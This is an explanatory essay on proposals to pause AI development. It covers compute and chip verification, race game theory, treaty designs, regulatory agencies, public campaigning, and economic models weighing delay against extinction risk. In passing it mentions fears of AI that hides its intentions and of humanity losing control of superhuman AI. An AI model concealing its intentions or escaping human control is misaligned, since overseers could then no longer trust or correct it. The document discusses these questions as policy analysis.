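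Some of these effects are easier to prevent than others. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, so an illegal developer would have to hire a large data centre, and governments can limit the number of such data centres abroad by refusing to export the chips. It is harder to stop people and money from moving. In Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026), the policy writer Dean Ball asks whether the United States would need capital controls to keep investors from funding chip factories, data centres and AI laboratories in third countries, and whether it would have to revoke the passports of AI researchers and chip engineers. He was asking about a pause that China had also agreed to, so he evidently did not think a deal between the two countries would be enough.

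Manheim accused Belrose of attacking a straw man. He wanted countries to restrict the most dangerous models immediately, but only as a step towards a worldwide agreement. She answered that calling a pause a stopgap does not bring about the agreement, and that the pause's supporters should say whether it would still be better than nothing without one. The answer depends partly on how long the pausing countries can wait.

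### How long can the leader stop?

A developer can pause for somewhat less time than its lead over its closest rival and still be first, so the size of the lead limits what it can gain by pausing. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gave the example of a West on the verge of dangerous AI with China two years behind and, with joking precision, put the right length for a pause at 1.9999 years. Nobody knows exactly how long the lead is or when dangerous AI is about to arrive, so supporters of such a pause advise being very conservative about both.

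Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that safety work takes 18 months and the takeoff leaves only 12. The developer with the 24-month lead can make up the missing six months by itself, but the one with the four-month lead can't.

Leads in 2026 were closer to the second case. If, as Amodei estimates, the American lead over China is 6 to 12 months, a six-month pause by all the American companies would use up at least half of it. Amodei heads one of the companies in the race, and a rival that steals a model or copies its methods can close the gap much faster than his estimate implies.

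A developer also needs a lead before it can burn one. Carlsmith points out that if every developer races to build up a lead to burn later, they may all end up without much of one. He contrasts burning a lead with dropping out of the race, which means slowing down even though others will overtake. A developer that dropped out could put more of its resources into safety research and give the results away, but the companies still racing would be about as dangerous as before.

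He also thinks people worried about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit that restraint involves a real trade-off. Democracies that restrain themselves might fall behind an authoritarian state that then uses AI to gain permanent military and economic dominance. An agreement could in principle freeze every country in its current position, but he would not be surprised if, in practice, restraint made the democracies lose some or all of their lead. The trade-off matters less to someone like Bensinger, who expects the first superhuman AI to kill everyone no matter who builds it.

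### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Carlsmith uses a simple example to argue that the race may be less hopeless than the prisoner's dilemma people often call it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In Carlsmith's example, if your country builds superintelligence and the other does not, there is a 50 per cent chance of extinction, and otherwise you get the world order you prefer. If the other country builds it first, the chance is 60 per cent, and otherwise you get the order it prefers. If neither rushes, the chance is 10 per cent, and the world order lies somewhere between the two.

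If a country's rival is going to rush, the country should rush too, because the risk of extinction will be lower, and the surviving world better, if it wins. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 per cent, so it makes sense only if winning is worth that added risk.

To see how much it would have to be worth, give extinction a value of 0, your preferred order a value of 1, the other country's order a value of v, and a world in which neither rushed a value halfway between the last two. (These values are an addition to his example.) Rushing alone is then worth 0.5 to you. Holding back is better, if the other country does the same, when

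0.9 × (1 + v) / 2 > 0.5,

which is true if v is more than about 0.11. So you would rush against a country that was holding back only if you thought life under its world order less than about a ninth as good as life under your own. In that case the race really is a prisoner's dilemma. If v is higher, it is what game theorists call a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Both holding back is then stable, because neither country gains by changing its mind alone. But both rushing is stable too.

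Which of these happens depends on what each country expects the other to do. Suppose that v is 0.5, that each country is equally likely to finish first if both rush, and that only the winner's system can cause extinction. The table shows what each combination of choices is worth to you.

| | The other country holds back | The other country rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

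Holding back is a country's better choice only if it thinks the other country is at least 46 per cent likely to do the same. That threshold rises to 84 per cent if v is 0.2 and falls to 23 per cent if v is 0.8. Countries that fear each other's rule therefore need much better evidence that the other will hold back.

The speed of takeoff affects how useful that evidence is. If the other country cheats and you find out in time to start racing again, your position is worth about 0.35. If its takeoff is over before you find out, your position is worth 0.20. If detection were certain and early, you would lose little by holding back first.

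Mutual restraint also fails if the extra time is wasted. If the risk is still 40 per cent when neither country rushes, v has to be above 0.67 for restraint to hold. Restraint also fails if one government does not believe in the danger. A government that puts the risk of extinction at 5 per cent if it rushes, and at 1 per cent if neither country does, will rush unless v is above 0.92. Carlsmith notes that such a government might not even want an agreement for everyone to slow down. But two rushing countries might be more dangerous than one, because either system could go wrong. Holding back can then be the best choice whatever the other side does.

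He argues that the United States and China should not assume they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each will race if it is convinced that the other will. He does not claim that the real incentives favour slowing down. His example leaves out third countries and the companies inside each country, whose interests differ from their governments'.

### What history offers

David Manheim and a commenter named Gerald Monroe argued in the September debate about whether countries had ever shown this kind of restraint. Monroe observed that the leaders of the United States, China, Russia and Israel all spoke of AI as a strategic necessity. He argued that the great powers had limited their nuclear weapons only after building enough to destroy one another, and then mainly because they were tired of paying for them. He thought Ukraine and Taiwan had reason to regret giving up nuclear arms.

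Manheim answered that countries had already done what Monroe called impossible, in the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the later American and Soviet arms limits. Monroe then offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name a very powerful technology, profitable or militarily useful in the short term, that countries had effectively banned in the last 150 years. Manheim proposed CFCs and human cloning. Countries had replaced CFCs, which destroy ozone but had a huge range of uses, with more expensive alternatives. They had also renounced human cloning, despite its promise for medicine. He admitted that neither was quite what Monroe had in mind.

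Monroe thought an AI pause was about as likely as every OPEC member pledging to stop producing oil within ten years. Manheim pointed out that OPEC exists to restrict output, even though each member would gain by producing more. Monroe replied that a cartel cuts production to raise its profits, which is very different from cutting it to zero.

The nuclear record is a better precedent for some kinds of pause than for others. No great power gave up the bomb before anyone had it, which is roughly what a ban on superintelligence would require. But rivals did agree to stop building up weapons they already had, and they kept most other countries from getting any. A cap on training at a level that both the United States and China have already reached would be closer to those agreements, although each country would still be giving up an advantage it hoped to gain. Manheim later conceded, in remarks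 that Astral Codex Ten reprinted, that Monroe had convinced him a full moratorium would be harder than he had argued from the nuclear analogy. He still rejected Monroe's view that a moratorium would take a series of extremely improbable events, because he thought countries would want to preserve the status quo.

The recombinant DNA pause, which the Future of Life Institute had cited as a precedent, gives less reason to expect that rivals would comply. It worked among Western biologists, who were few and mostly in the United States, but the Soviet Union used the same techniques in its secret biological weapons programme. There are far more AI researchers, and they live all over the world.

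### Counting chips and checking training runs

Tracking hardware is the best hope of catching anyone who breaks a pause. As Carlsmith notes, frontier AI runs on specialised chips whose production depends on a few companies, including ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC, which makes the chips. Governments could record who buys the chips and send inspectors to count them. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much power. Monroe, despite his doubts about a pause, thought authorities could locate any collection of 10,000 or more top chips from its electricity use or the heat it gives off.

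Counting chips does not show what they are being used for, because the same machines can answer customers' questions one week and train a forbidden model the next. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a three-part way to check. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory for inspectors to retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how the model in the snapshot was produced. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could collect a large number without inspectors knowing. He designed the scheme to keep developers' data and models confidential, but parts of it were still research problems.

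Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of chips, because a large run uses so many. If a secret run used 5 per cent of a country's registered chips and inspectors examined the records of 100 chips chosen at random, they would miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. Sampling registered chips would not detect a run on unregistered ones, so the scheme depends on chip tracking. Carlsmith lists several later ideas, including chips that report their location, connect only to approved partners or certify what they have been used to train.

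Inspectors also need to know what counts as a violation. *AI breakout time* considers freezing each company at its present level, letting the others catch up with the leader but go no further, prohibiting certain dangerous capabilities, and limiting how many chips anyone may own or how much computation may go into one run. The post argues that a limit based on breakout time would be better than any of these. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it means how long a country would need to make the material for a bomb once it decided to. For AI, it means how long a skilled team that broke the rules would need to build something dangerous, which is also how long others would have to react.

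If a country expels the inspectors and starts training, other countries might have to respond with force, because counting chips would do little to stop it. Carlsmith thinks the threat of cyberattacks or air strikes may have to back any agreement. He also suggests that countries could deliberately build their approved data centres where others could destroy them. That might make promises more credible, but in a crisis it would also give each side a reason to strike first.

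### Why a limit weakens with time

How long a cap on computation remains effective depends on how fast algorithms improve. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a cheat with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years with a leader that had stopped. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the interval and for a case in which AI triples the speed of research on algorithms.

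| Computation needed halves every | Cheat with 10% of the leader's computing power catches up in | Cheat with 1% catches up in |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 5 months | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 2.7 months (three times the middle rate) | 9 months | 18 months |

Finding more of the hidden chips helps, but each tenfold reduction in their number adds only the same number of months. A pause might slow research on algorithms and AI might speed it up, but satellites cannot photograph that research. One country could therefore be confident that another is building no new data centres and still not know whether it has a secret group of researchers working with uncounted chips.

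Cheaper hardware makes enforcement harder still. At the rates used earlier for overhangs, the cost of a given result falls by a factor of about 400 in five years if neither rate slows. A training run that cost $1 billion at the start of a pause would cost about $2.5 million after five years and well under $10,000 after ten. If a pause halved both rates, the cost would still fall to about $2.5 million in ten years. Governments that began by supervising a few very large companies would eventually have to supervise almost anyone.

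Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that sooner or later people could train a dangerous model on laptops. Governments would then have to ban more and more ordinary computers or accept that somebody would train one. He could imagine a total stop gaining a few decades at most. When he entered drastic limits on computation into a forecasting tool that predicted a singularity in 2040, he could push the date back no further than 2070.

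Carlsmith expects less, guessing that a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident for at least a few years, and perhaps a fair amount longer, that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world. He considers secret work on algorithms a serious and possibly fatal problem for pauses that last decades. Enforcement would therefore work better for modest pauses than for indefinite ones.

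### Drafts of an agreement

Proposals for an international pause usually borrow from existing arrangements, such as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty with its inspectors, the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which countries coordinate their export controls. The proposals differ mostly in how much they rely on consent. Carlsmith describes a range from agreements that every country joins voluntarily to rules that one powerful country imposes on the rest.

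The most voluntary mechanism is a treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted in 2025. Its sole purpose is to halt further AI progress, and the institute's researchers focused on the case in which the United States and China both cooperate in getting other countries to adopt it. In 2024 Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would use both rewards and pressure to bring other countries into a common regime. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues put some hope in a third mechanism that needs no agreement, in which countries hold one another back by threatening to sabotage any AI project that gets too far ahead. Carlsmith thinks this looks dangerously unstable, partly because it works only while nobody has an effective defence against sabotage.

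Coercion has dangers even when it succeeds. His main worry about international restraint is that it would concentrate power, either in a single worldwide AI project or in one country with enough military superiority to enforce the rules. Voluntary agreement avoids some of this danger but is harder to get.

*Deconfusing pauses* distinguishes a long-term moratorium on artificial general intelligence, which would need unprecedented international cooperation, from slowing development, which individual countries can do through ordinary regulation and economic measures. A country that slows down alone still gives up part of its lead, but it can adjust its pace as it learns what its rivals are doing.

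### Who would say that it was over?

Ball's first question in Marginal Revolution was what would have to be true for a pause between the United States and China to end, who would decide whether that condition had been met, and what would happen if the two sides disagreed. Karnofsky's test in *We're Not Ready* is that the risk of catastrophe be negligible. This would not settle the question, because two governments could easily disagree about what is negligible, especially if one was about to fall behind.

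Within one country, a regulator that builds no AI itself can settle this by reviewing a company's safety case, which is a detailed argument that the company's next system will not cause a disaster. The regulator's staff see the company's secrets but do not pass them on, and the company's competitors carry on as before. Aviation authorities certify aircraft in much the same way.

Carlsmith explains why it is difficult for rivals to make resuming training depend on international approval. If the United States had to submit its safety case to an international body, it would assume that anything it revealed would soon reach Beijing. If it also suspected China of running a secret project, it would expect that project to use the American algorithms at once. Requiring permission to resume could therefore help countries that cheat and shorten the pause for everyone.

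Countries could avoid the problem by sharing all their methods, but the leader would have to give its rivals its most valuable secrets. They could agree to stop without a procedure for restarting, but he expects fewer governments to sign, and the agreement would make no provision for the alignment research the pause is meant to allow. He also mentions more neutral examiners, or AI systems that could check a safety case without revealing its contents. Nobody has yet shown that either would work between hostile governments.

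### A pause that never ends

Matthew Barnett, another participant in the September debate, took seriously the possibility that a pause would last far longer than its supporters intended. He noted that some past moratoriums ended soon, including the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. But the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear testing led to a permanent treaty in 1963, and many countries have lasting bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit.

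The division between the two classes is not clear-cut. The gain-of-function moratorium lasted three years, longer than many of the pauses proposed for AI. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests broke down when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, before the treaty replaced it. AI has features of both classes. Companies would press to resume training because there is far more money in AI than there ever was in human cloning. But nobody has safety rules for superhuman AI comparable to those that biologists agreed on within a year or so in the 1970s.

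Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10 and 50 per cent. He defined such a pause as legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end, though they might not last for ever. Governments could impose one openly, or regulate so strictly that nobody could build advanced AI. They could also keep extending a short pause, as Germany did after the Fukushima accident of 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear power became part of a plan to close every reactor. Barnett thought extension was the natural outcome, because people fear an AI that hides its intentions and he knew of no way to prove that a system was not doing so. He doubted that developers could supply such proof within decades if governments demanded it. The longer a pause lasted, the more governments would also fear the sudden jump that an overhang might cause.

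Barnett then argued that maintaining such a pause for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. Governments cannot even eliminate tax havens, and a country that defied an AI ban would stand to gain far more than a tax haven does. He thought it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10^24 operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. Davidson had assumed 10^36 operations with the algorithms of 2020, so if Barnett is right, better algorithms could in time remove most of that difference of twelve orders of magnitude. To stop such progress in algorithms, governments would have to monitor research papers and conversations that people normally regard as free speech. Barnett agreed that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state, and would have accepted one if a catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he did not think the evidence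 came close to showing that.

The anonymous researcher who proposed the conditional pause agreed with him about the evidence, but thought a police state was necessary only if AI research and hardware were allowed to keep improving. The researcher thought it would be much easier to ban those improvements as well. This is a good answer for hardware, because a few factories make the best chips. It is a weaker answer for algorithms, because Barnett expected a ban on improving them to need intrusive monitoring.

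Alexander called the worry about world dictatorship silly. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that global treaties normally fail because countries do not sign them or do not comply, and that even voters who dislike AI would not let anyone take away their laptops. He was less dismissive of the idea that a pause could last. He argued that people a hundred years ago would have said only a very competent police state could stop Californians from building houses, but California had effectively done so with ordinary regulation. That example supports Barnett's third route to an indefinite pause, though California only has to restrict building within its own borders, while a pause would also have to hold in other countries.

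Barnett persuaded Manheim that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but not that a policy would stay in place indefinitely once people agreed it was no longer needed. Manheim compared a moratorium to a ban on nuclear tests that lets laboratories continue the research behind better power stations. Under his proposal, experts would permit particular kinds of AI as they learned to make them safe. But he also wanted permanent restrictions on any system that was not "pretty rigorously provably safe". If nobody ever finds such a proof for the most capable systems, his policy would be hard to distinguish from the indefinite pause Barnett feared.

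Belrose shared Barnett's fear. She estimated the risk of catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1 to 2 per cent, and the risk of tyranny, if an international pause worked, at 30 to 40 per cent. Manheim objected that the risk of tyranny depended on whether a working pause meant a new world body with its own armed forces or an ordinary treaty with inspectors from several countries. Belrose allowed that an ordinary treaty might be enough, but thought a pause would very likely need a global authority. Inspectors could probably enforce a pause without such an authority for a few years, while frontier training still requires enormous data centres, but probably not after several decades of cheaper chips and better algorithms.

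## What could be done instead of a pause, and what would delay cost?

In the September 2023 debate, many people who opposed an immediate pause still wanted governments to restrain AI developers. Some wanted an authority that could examine and ban dangerous models, and others looked for ways to slow progress without stopping it. These plans take time to set up, so their value, like that of a pause, depends on takeoff speed.

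### An agency with the power to refuse

Manheim wanted his pause to lead to a permanent approval system. Regulators would sort future models into three classes, much as the European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI. Developers could release low-risk models freely, would need approval for high-risk ones, and could not build the most dangerous ones. Astral Codex Ten compares the proposed regulator to the US Food and Drug Administration, with a fast track for small models and trivial new uses of existing ones.

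Manheim did not think anyone could monitor or enforce a pause in 2023, so he started with national measures. Under his proposal, developers would register any model larger than GPT-3, describe its training data and intended uses, and state in advance what capabilities they expected it to have. Governments would enforce existing laws when people used AI to break them. Each country would also immediately pass a law that, from 2025, would ban any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international body had reviewed it. Manheim wanted this deadline because he feared that disputes about jobs and copyright would otherwise draw attention away from the larger risks.

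One commenter objected that Manheim's case for urgency rested partly on specialised systems, such as a model that could design toxic chemicals, which a limit on large language models would not affect. Manheim answered that governments needed to track computation for both kinds of model. But a specialised model can be quite small, so governments would have to track far more than frontier training.

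Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, wanted the US government to monitor AI development and be able to stop it. He was not asking for a pause in 2023, and thought one would help only if governments used it to set up controls that remained afterwards. Under his plan, a regulator would follow the leading projects and predict what their models could do, developers would mark their models' output so that investigators could trace it, and the law would protect whistleblowers. To be able to stop development, the government would license the most advanced systems, record who owned the hardware, tighten export controls, and have emergency powers. The regulator could halt a single developer or all dangerous development, but the President and eventually Congress would have to confirm a general halt.

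Larsen thought there was a more than 20 per cent chance that AI would be capable of causing a catastrophe by 2030. He estimated that the computation available to laboratories was growing fourfold a year, while the amount needed for dangerous AI was falling by a factor of 2.5 a year. At these rates, the gap would shrink tenfold each year, so a laboratory with a thousandth of the necessary computation would have enough in three years. The regulator would have to be working well before then and keep lowering the amount of computation people could own without supervision.

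He therefore wanted the regulator to decide which models needed a licence based on their computation, cost, size and predicted abilities, and to be able to change these criteria without a new law. Commenters pointed out that with so much discretion, the policy would be only as good as the regulator, and some feared that large companies or the effective altruism movement would have too much influence over it.

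Alexander expected regulators to be too cautious. In Astral Codex Ten he wrote that the United States had had no major nuclear accident since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in 1975, because the commission had stopped anyone from building nuclear plants. But a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, and many plants already under construction opened after 1975. His broader point about overcautious regulators is still plausible, though excessive caution is easier to accept if the alternative might be extinction.

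By 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was asking for a similar agency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he described political institutions as very slow. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he wanted compulsory tests, run by qualified outsiders, for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that failed. Anthropic had previously supported laws that mainly required companies to disclose information, but Amodei now thought these were not enough.

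*Radical Optionality* advises governments to avoid heavy regulation in the short term while they acquire the information, staff and legal powers to regulate well later. This is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty if several years pass between clear signs of danger and the danger itself. If takeoff lasted several months, a government might only have time to use the powers it already had.

### Who would control the controls?

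Quintin Pope feared that regulating AI would make it easier for a few people to dominate everyone else. He expected AI to concentrate power even without regulation, because it is easier to control than people are. A developer can try thousands of prompts on a model, choose exactly what its training rewards, and alter its internal workings directly. The best models are so expensive that only rich organisations can build them. Pope concluded that governments, companies and wealthy people would eventually be able to turn money directly into extremely loyal intelligence. He thought a government might already be able to search most of its citizens' electronic messages for dissent using a model no more capable than GPT-4.

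He did not oppose every restriction. He thought a pause that held back all the leading laboratories equally would reduce concentration, because smaller developers could catch up. Stein-Perlman had seen that catching up as a drawback, because he thought coordination would be harder with more leading developers when AI became dangerous.

Pope was most worried about a panel with broad freedom to approve or refuse uses of AI. He thought political factions would fight to control it, and its members would have a reason never to admit that anyone had solved alignment, since they would lose their power. He wanted such a panel to consider only narrow safety questions, using the most objective measures available. Larsen wanted broad discretion because narrow rules go out of date, and they would do so sooner in a faster takeoff.

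PauseAI proposes an international agency that would have to approve model releases and all training runs above a certain size, such as a billion parameters. The Intelligence Curse, a collection of essays on how AI could concentrate power, points out that this threshold is smaller than GPT-2 and that the agency could overrule individual countries. PauseAI concedes that centralising AI might make takeovers more likely by creating "a single point of failure".

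The anonymous researcher who proposed the conditional pause accepted most of Pope's reasons for thinking that AI is easy to control, but objected that Pope had not dealt with the obvious difficulty that AI may become much more intelligent than the people controlling it. The concentration of power among people, which worried Pope, matters much less if people lose control of AI. But if they keep control, a fast takeoff could concentrate power further, because a developer only a few months ahead might have far more capable systems than everyone else.

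### Slowing research down

Calero wanted governments to be able to slow AI progress by different amounts as they learned more. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* he proposes a yearly cap on each company's total computation for research and development. Below the cap, companies would pay a tax that rises more and more steeply as they use more, with an exemption for small companies. Any single training run would have a separate limit.

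He did not want to rely on that last limit alone, because it does not control how quickly algorithms improve. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computation for research, of which 10 go into its final training run, roughly the share Calero estimated. A ban on runs larger than 10 units would still let it use the other 90 for experiments, and the better algorithms that resulted would make each new 10-unit run more capable. A cap of 50 units on the total would force it to give up many of those experiments. Calero acknowledged that limits on training also slow algorithms somewhat, since some methods work only in very large models. His example was step-by-step reasoning, which would not have worked in a model as small as GPT-2.

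Calero kept the limit on single training runs for two reasons. Without it, a company might put its entire research allowance into one enormous model. A cap on research also takes a while to have much effect, because models trained in the next few months will mostly use methods already known. So the limit on training runs would probably matter more in a takeoff of less than a year, even though Calero treats it as a backstop.

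A cap suits a danger that appears suddenly once models pass a certain level, while a tax suits harms that grow gradually, such as social disruption. A tax at a fixed rate will restrain companies less as AI becomes more profitable, though this also releases some of the overhang. Companies could earn a higher cap by showing that they can manage faster progress safely, which would give them a commercial reason to do safety research.

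A cap on research computation would be harder to enforce than a limit on training runs. A company spreads its research over a huge number of small experiments, and it could record some of them as work for customers or split into several firms. Calero suggested that inspectors compare figures from each company's own accounting system with the total computation the company owns, but a dishonest company could falsify those figures. Caps on individual companies would also hold back only the leaders, so their rivals could catch up.

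He rejected a ban on new data centres because it would restrict ordinary uses of AI as much as frontier research. It would also affect specialised scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. He suggested a different tax to address mass unemployment. It would apply to the use of AI, with higher rates for more capable systems if those turned out to be the ones replacing workers. The tax could not be very high, or firms would switch to models that anyone can download and run on their own computers.

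Somebody would still have to decide when to tighten or loosen the restrictions. Calero suggested that some restrictions could tighten automatically when tests or economic figures passed a set threshold, because governments might act too slowly. This would help in a fast takeoff if officials had chosen good thresholds beforehand.

### The dispute over public campaigning

Holly Elmore argued that people worried about AI had spent too much effort on quiet work with companies and officials. She pointed to animal welfare, where some groups negotiate with meat producers while more radical ones break into farms and film the conditions. A company is more willing to make a deal with the moderates when it fears what the radicals might do. Elmore thought protests could help researchers who want access to frontier models, or politicians who want stricter laws, in the same way.

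She also thought the public was ready. In the week after the March 2023 letter, between 58 and 61 per cent of American adults told the polling firm YouGov that they supported a pause, depending on the wording, though the research group Rethink Priorities found only 51 per cent when it repeated the poll. Respondents gave up nothing by saying yes, so these figures do not show how many would support a pause if it meant giving something up.

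Elmore wanted to start early because nobody knew how long it would take to win support or what level of AI would be dangerous. She thought even clumsy rules could help. She noted that US federal agencies took an average of 3.4 years to complete an environmental assessment, and said such a delay would be "a godsend" if catastrophe might be five years away. She most feared that the issue would become partisan. If Donald Trump adopted the slogan "Pause AI", for example, his opponents might turn against it overnight.

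The anonymous researcher feared that a successful campaign would make companies and governments do what looked safe. Companies might replace their safety researchers with compliance and publicity staff, because the most useful alignment work is technical and hard to explain. Governments might pass the equivalent of bans on plastic straws. If the public turned against reinforcement learning from human feedback and regulators made it very burdensome, companies might turn to AI systems that improve themselves, which the researcher thought would be much more dangerous. Public controversy could also prevent legislators from making deals they might otherwise reach quietly.

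These are real risks, but the argument depends on laboratories doing good safety work without outside pressure. The researcher argued that OpenAI cared at least a little about safety, citing its 2023 promise to put a large effort into aligning superintelligence. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for that work.

Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, argued that campaigners might achieve more by demanding that AI meet reasonable safety conditions than by demanding that developers stop. He drew an analogy with people who oppose new housing near their homes. They usually say that they only want houses to be affordable, attractive to existing residents and harmless to birds, and do not describe themselves as opponents of housing. Such conditions are hard to argue with, even if they end up preventing construction.

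One reader of Clare's *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* thought the disagreement was mostly about wording and choice of policy. Another thought Clare had misunderstood the slogan's purpose. This reader argued that regulation is slow and weak, and that a campaign for a pause does more good by making AI companies disreputable, so that they lose money and talented staff. The reader thought Clare's approach would do this poorly because it presents AI as acceptable once it meets certain conditions.

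When US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres, Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, called a pause bad policy and even worse politics. One of his arguments is that AI development is going better than one might have expected, so starting again would probably give a worse result. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that people would use a pause to improve the current course of development, not replace it with a random one. This answers his argument only if they would use the time well.

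Campaigners also disagree about what to tell people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI with persuading more than a hundred parliamentarians to support AI safety measures by talking about extinction, but it recommends starting with more familiar concerns when addressing the public. It also cites experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, in which hearing about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. These results weaken the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present problems, although the experiments did not test whether anyone took political action.

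A mass movement can also attract people its leaders do not control. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that a man linked to a violent attack in 2026 had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public discussion server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all forms of violence and intimidation.

### What might go wrong while people wait?

Any of these plans would, if it worked, delay the benefits of AI along with its dangers. Alexander put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20 per cent. He also thought that without AI there was a more than 50 per cent chance that people would be dead or their societies in steep decline within a century. He feared engineered diseases most, followed by economic stagnation, authoritarian government and falling birth rates.

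But in Astral Codex Ten he argued that short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much safer without adding much to these other dangers, which he expected to take a few generations to become critical. The following calculation, which is not his, shows how the trade-off changes with the length of the delay. It spreads a 50 per cent risk of collapse evenly over a hundred years and assumes that safe AI would remove the rest of that risk. With no delay, the chance of a good outcome is 80 per cent. A delay is worthwhile if

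(chance of avoiding collapse during the delay) × (1 − AI risk after the delay) > 0.8.

| Delay | Chance of collapse during the delay | AI risk must fall from 20 per cent to below |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.3 per cent | 19.7 per cent |
| 1 year | 0.7 per cent | 19.4 per cent |
| 10 years | 6.7 per cent | 14.3 per cent |
| 30 years | 18.8 per cent | 1.5 per cent |

On these assumptions, even a guarantee of perfectly safe AI would not justify waiting more than about 32 years. The calculation overstates the case against delay in some ways, since Alexander expected most of the danger to come late in the century and severe decline is less bad than extinction. The anonymous researcher also thought people could keep making progress without AI, for instance by enhancing human abilities or emulating brains. Barnett thought Alexander's forecast of decline was almost as far-fetched as predicting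 that governments would try to ban AI worldwide. Anyone who shares these doubts can accept a much longer delay. Elmore thought Alexander should also have considered the possibility that nobody ever solves alignment, in which case waiting longer would not make AI safe.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Charles Jones (2024), an economist at Stanford, compared the value of economic growth with the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma*. In his simplest model, society uses advanced AI for T years and then stops. While it uses AI, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and there is a constant risk δ of extinction each year. Society chooses T to maximise

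e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

The first part is the probability that humanity survives for T years. The second is how good life is after those T years, where c₀ is consumption today and u measures the well-being that consumption provides, with extinction counted as zero.

Using AI for a little longer makes the survivors richer but risks losing everything. At the best time to stop, the two effects are equal:

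g × u′(c)c = δ × u(c), or u(c) / (u′(c)c) = g/δ.

The left side of the second equation is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones takes this ratio to be about 6 in the United States today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption adds less to their well-being. Society should stop when the ratio reaches g/δ.

Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year (g) and carries a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction (δ), so g/δ is 10. The answer then depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable to people as they consume more, which economists measure with γ.

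| γ | Stop after | Consumption by then | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33 per cent |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4 per cent |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 times | 2 per cent |

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to become enormously rich. When γ is 2, well-being approaches a ceiling, so society accepts much less risk for the sake of growth. The annual risk matters just as much. If it is 2 per cent, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should not use AI at all.

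Jones also considers AI that helps people live longer. People then accept much more risk, because they are risking their lives for longer lives, and an extra year of life loses value more slowly than extra consumption does.

The simple model does not include a takeoff. Its annual risk is constant, whereas people who fear a takeoff expect most of the danger to come when AI first becomes able to overpower humanity, after which nobody could choose to stop using it. The model also leaves out safety research. If research during a pause halved the annual risk, the chance of extinction over the same 40 years would fall from 33 to 18 per cent.

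### Waiting to learn, and waiting to live longer

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman added learning about risk in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology could make many industries more productive but might also turn out to be disastrous, and some industries that had adopted it could not then switch back to the old technology. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the new technology is safe. The best policy is therefore to adopt it slowly at first and faster later.

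Acemoglu and Lensman found that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it later, if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. This gives some support to caution in a fast takeoff, though their model is about adopting a technology, not training more powerful versions of it. The case for waiting is weaker if industries can easily reverse a decision to adopt, or if people learn about the dangers mainly by using the technology.

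Nick Bostrom sees less reason to wait in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only the interests of people now alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive will eventually die without it. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and successful superintelligence would give them 1,400, roughly their life expectancy if they kept the death rate of a healthy young adult. Developing it would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe was below about 97 per cent.

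That compares developing superintelligence with never developing it. Waiting can still be better than going ahead immediately if it lowers the risk quickly enough. Suppose 1 per cent of people now alive die during each year of delay, and the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent. A year's delay would be worthwhile only if it brought the risk below about 19.2 per cent. Bostrom found that in many cases the best course was to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when safety work reduces the risk fastest. This is close to the surgical pause that Alexander described in 2023.

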